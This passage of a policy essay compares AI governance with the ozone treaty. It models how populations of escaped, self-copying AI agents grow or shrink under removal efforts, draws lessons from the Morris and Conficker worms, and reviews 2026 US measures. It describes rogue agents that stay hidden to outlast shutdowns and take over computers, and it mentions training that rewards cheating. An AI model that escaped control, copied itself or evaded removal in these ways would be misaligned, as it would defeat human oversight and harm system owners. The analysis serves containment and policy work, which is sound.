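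*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also lists several ways developers can get around a limit on training, such as training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train it originally. The paper quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, and *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a limit on this would erode in the same way as a limit on training.

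The Montreal Protocol's members tightened its rules as they learned more. *Keep the Future Human* would similarly let an international agency lower the cap as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would go further by restricting research that makes training more efficient. This restriction follows from their argument, but it is a much heavier burden than anything in the ozone treaty, which never had to ban research on chlorine.

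Tradable permits are also less suitable for AI than they were for chemicals. The damage from CFCs depends on the total amount released, so it makes no difference which company uses an allowance. Who holds a permit matters a great deal for AI, because one careless developer could cause an outbreak that ten careful ones would not.

Without a good substitute, governments would also want to know when the cap ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment, including the Montreal Protocol, and found none that specified when the whole treaty should end. The Montreal Protocol hardly needs such a clause, since few people want CFCs back. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months'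 notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre.

### Trade with countries that stay out

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions have also inspired proposals for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one in which an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an agreement that would deny advanced chips to countries outside it and offer technical support to those inside, much as the ozone treaty combined a trade threat with the Multilateral Fund.

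Chips are the most promising target because they are physical goods made in a few factories, but the United States has struggled to control them. According to Lau and colleagues, Chinese developers could rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16, 2026. Unlike CFCs, which had to be delivered to the factories that used them, chips can be used from another continent.

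Restricting AI products would be harder still. Customs officers could not have recognized a circuit board cleaned with CFCs, and they would have the same trouble with a product whose designer had used a forbidden model.

The United States and China matter most and are also the hardest to pressure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, a developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Trade pressure could help the two governments bring in other countries, but it is unlikely to make them reach an agreement with each other. Barrett's model of the ozone treaty implies that both would have to join first to get the others past the tipping point.

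The Stimson Center sees a more basic difficulty for treaties on cyberspace, which is that they would have to address many problems, while ozone depletion was one well-defined risk. It traces most of these problems to anonymity. Governments also disagree about how urgent they are. An agreement on rogue agents could avoid part of this difficulty by covering only one kind of harm, but it would still need a way to establish whose agents they were.

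### A chemical that decays and an agent that copies itself

Even a perfect ban on new dangerous models would leave the agents that had already escaped. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar problem with the CFCs already in the air, but they could afford to wait. Once emissions of CFC-12 stop, the amount in the atmosphere falls roughly as follows, with *t* in years:

S(t) = S(0) × e^(−t/100)

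After a century about 37 percent is left. This is slow, but nobody has to do anything to make it happen.

A population of agents that copy themselves follows a different equation:

N(next week) = N(this week) × (1 + copying rate − removal rate)

The population shrinks only while people remove agents faster than the agents copy themselves. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 agents are at large and copying adds 10 percent a week.

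| | Removal of 5% a week | Removal of 15% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly change | +5% | −5% |
| After 10 weeks | 1,629 agents | 599 agents |
| After 26 weeks | 3,556 agents | 264 agents |
| After 52 weeks | 12,643 agents | 69 agents |

Cutting CFC emissions by half does roughly half the good of ending them, but removing agents at half the necessary rate only slows their growth. If defenders relaxed after a year and removal fell back to 5 percent, the last 69 agents would become about 880 a year later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes how defenders might relax too early. Rogue agents might stay quiet while operators had systems switched off, and the operators would be tempted to restore everything before they had found the last copy.

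Defenders can also reduce the copying rate. In the example, preventing all copying while removing 5 percent a week works as well as tripling the removal rate. Better passwords and quicker fixes for software flaws would help whatever the agents' goals, just as a broken seal warns a buyer whatever the poisoner's motive.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, developed a fuller model of this kind. They count only active systems that can help add more, so they exclude stolen weights that nobody is running. If the agents work separately, the population grows whenever each agent's chance of success is high enough to make up for losses, however many agents there are. If the agents work together, a larger group may be better at breaking into computers, in which case the population declines below a critical size and grows above it.

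Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group loses 10 percent of its agents in each period, and that a successful joint attack increases the group by half. The group then breaks even if its attacks succeed 20 percent of the time. If 100 agents succeed 10 percent of the time, the group shrinks by an average of 5 percent per period. If 1,000 of the same agents succeed 30 percent of the time, it grows by an average of 5 percent.

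A developer could therefore test a small group of agents, see it fail to spread and wrongly conclude that a large group would fail too. Crawley and Tanaka propose testing gradually larger groups in controlled conditions. In the model, defenders would not have to find every agent. Once they had pushed the population below the critical size, it would shrink under the same pressure that had not contained it before.

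Nobody has measured such a threshold, and Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory. The theory assumes that agents do not run short of computers to take over and that defenders find large groups no more easily than small ones. Both assumptions make an outbreak look harder to stop than it might be.

How fast defenders could remove agents would depend on where the agents ran. If the agents used stolen credentials to run on a developer's service, the developer could cancel the credentials. If they ran downloaded weights on hijacked machines, nobody could shut them all down centrally. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that no party could enforce a shutdown once a population like this was at large. It suggests that companies limit in advance how many agents can run and how much the agents can spend.

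*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses a proposal to send other AI agents to hunt down rogue ones. The hunters would probably need to be as unconstrained as the rogue agents. That seems a poor remedy unless people are much more confident that they can control the hunters.

### Two earlier worms

Worms, programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves, show how hard removal can be. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that, by a common but rough estimate, reached 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, so that administrators could not stop it by making a computer falsely report that it had one. The copies piled up until the machines became too slow to use.

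Many organizations disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from emails explaining the repair. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, where experts could collect reports and send out warnings. The center was a sensible response to the confusion, and it could help with later attacks whatever flaw they used.

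But better coordination did not fix the software flaws. The worm spread partly through a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, sometimes with an attacker's instructions. Some programming languages already prevented this automatically, but rewriting existing software in them would have been very expensive. Twenty years later, the Conficker worm also used a buffer overflow.

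The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Microsoft had already released a fix, but about a third of machines still lacked it in January 2009. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses, where the worm's makers could leave instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the addresses in advance and took control of them. The group largely cut the makers off, though it made two small mistakes in March 2009 that let them update some of the machines.

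The infected machines kept contacting these addresses, which gave researchers an unusually good record of the clean-up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used data for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. It counted the infected machines' own internet addresses hour by hour, because one computer may use many addresses over a week. After their peak, infections in the median country fell by 37 percent a year. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

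Some governments and internet providers had set up national centres to warn people whose computers were infected and help them remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of these centres on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how fast they declined. Only a few countries had a centre, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Some providers may also have ignored Conficker because its makers could no longer use it. Ignoring it was probably a mistake, since an infected computer was open to other attacks. About 15 percent of the internet addresses linked to a newer and more dangerous network of hijacked computers also appeared in the Conficker data.

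Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected with the worm. The researchers recommend automatic updates, including for unlicensed copies of Windows. Such updates protect people who never read a warning, as the switch from capsules to caplets did.

A decline of 37 percent a year is about 0.9 percent a week. If defenders removed AI agents no faster than that, the population would grow even if copying added 1 percent a week. Removal might well be faster, because a capable AI model needs powerful chips, and the company that owns them would notice more readily than the owner of an old home computer if someone else were using them. But Conficker's makers had abandoned it, while AI agents might change their methods when people tried to remove them. Cutting off Conficker's makers also worked because the infected machines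 waited for instructions, which agents running their own model would not need.

### What governments have agreed so far

Most current US measures concern procedure. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord on advanced AI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might notice a training task that rewards cheating, but the company would decide what to do about it.

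Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Like the early CERT, the channel could help the two governments respond to an outbreak but doesn't make one less likely. It could still lead to stronger commitments. The Vienna Convention of 1985 also committed governments only to cooperate, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later.

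A June 2026 executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make review mandatory. According to MeriTalk, their American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

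The bill's pre-release review comes closer to acting on a cause, because it could stop a dangerous model while only its developer has the weights. But it could miss models that cause outbreaks. Reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, which might not reveal whether the model tends to exceed its instructions. Because they would examine models before release, they might also never see one that is only used internally. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face break-in was for OpenAI's internal research.

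The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, does cover internal use. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model for 45 days, then another 90, after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Such an order could shut down agents on a developer's own computers but would do little about copies elsewhere. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, is now rewriting it to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau and colleagues.

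Congress is also considering stricter limits on chip exports, which it may attach to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The ban would restrict hardware that an outbreak would need, but its purpose is to slow a rival country. It would not prevent an outbreak that began in an American company and spread through American data centres.

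The incoming Democratic majorities have so far mainly promised investigations, including into how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Gottheimer has named accountability for rogue agents as a possible subject of legislation. A new caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus could help lawmakers choose a better target, but it cannot compel companies to answer its questions.
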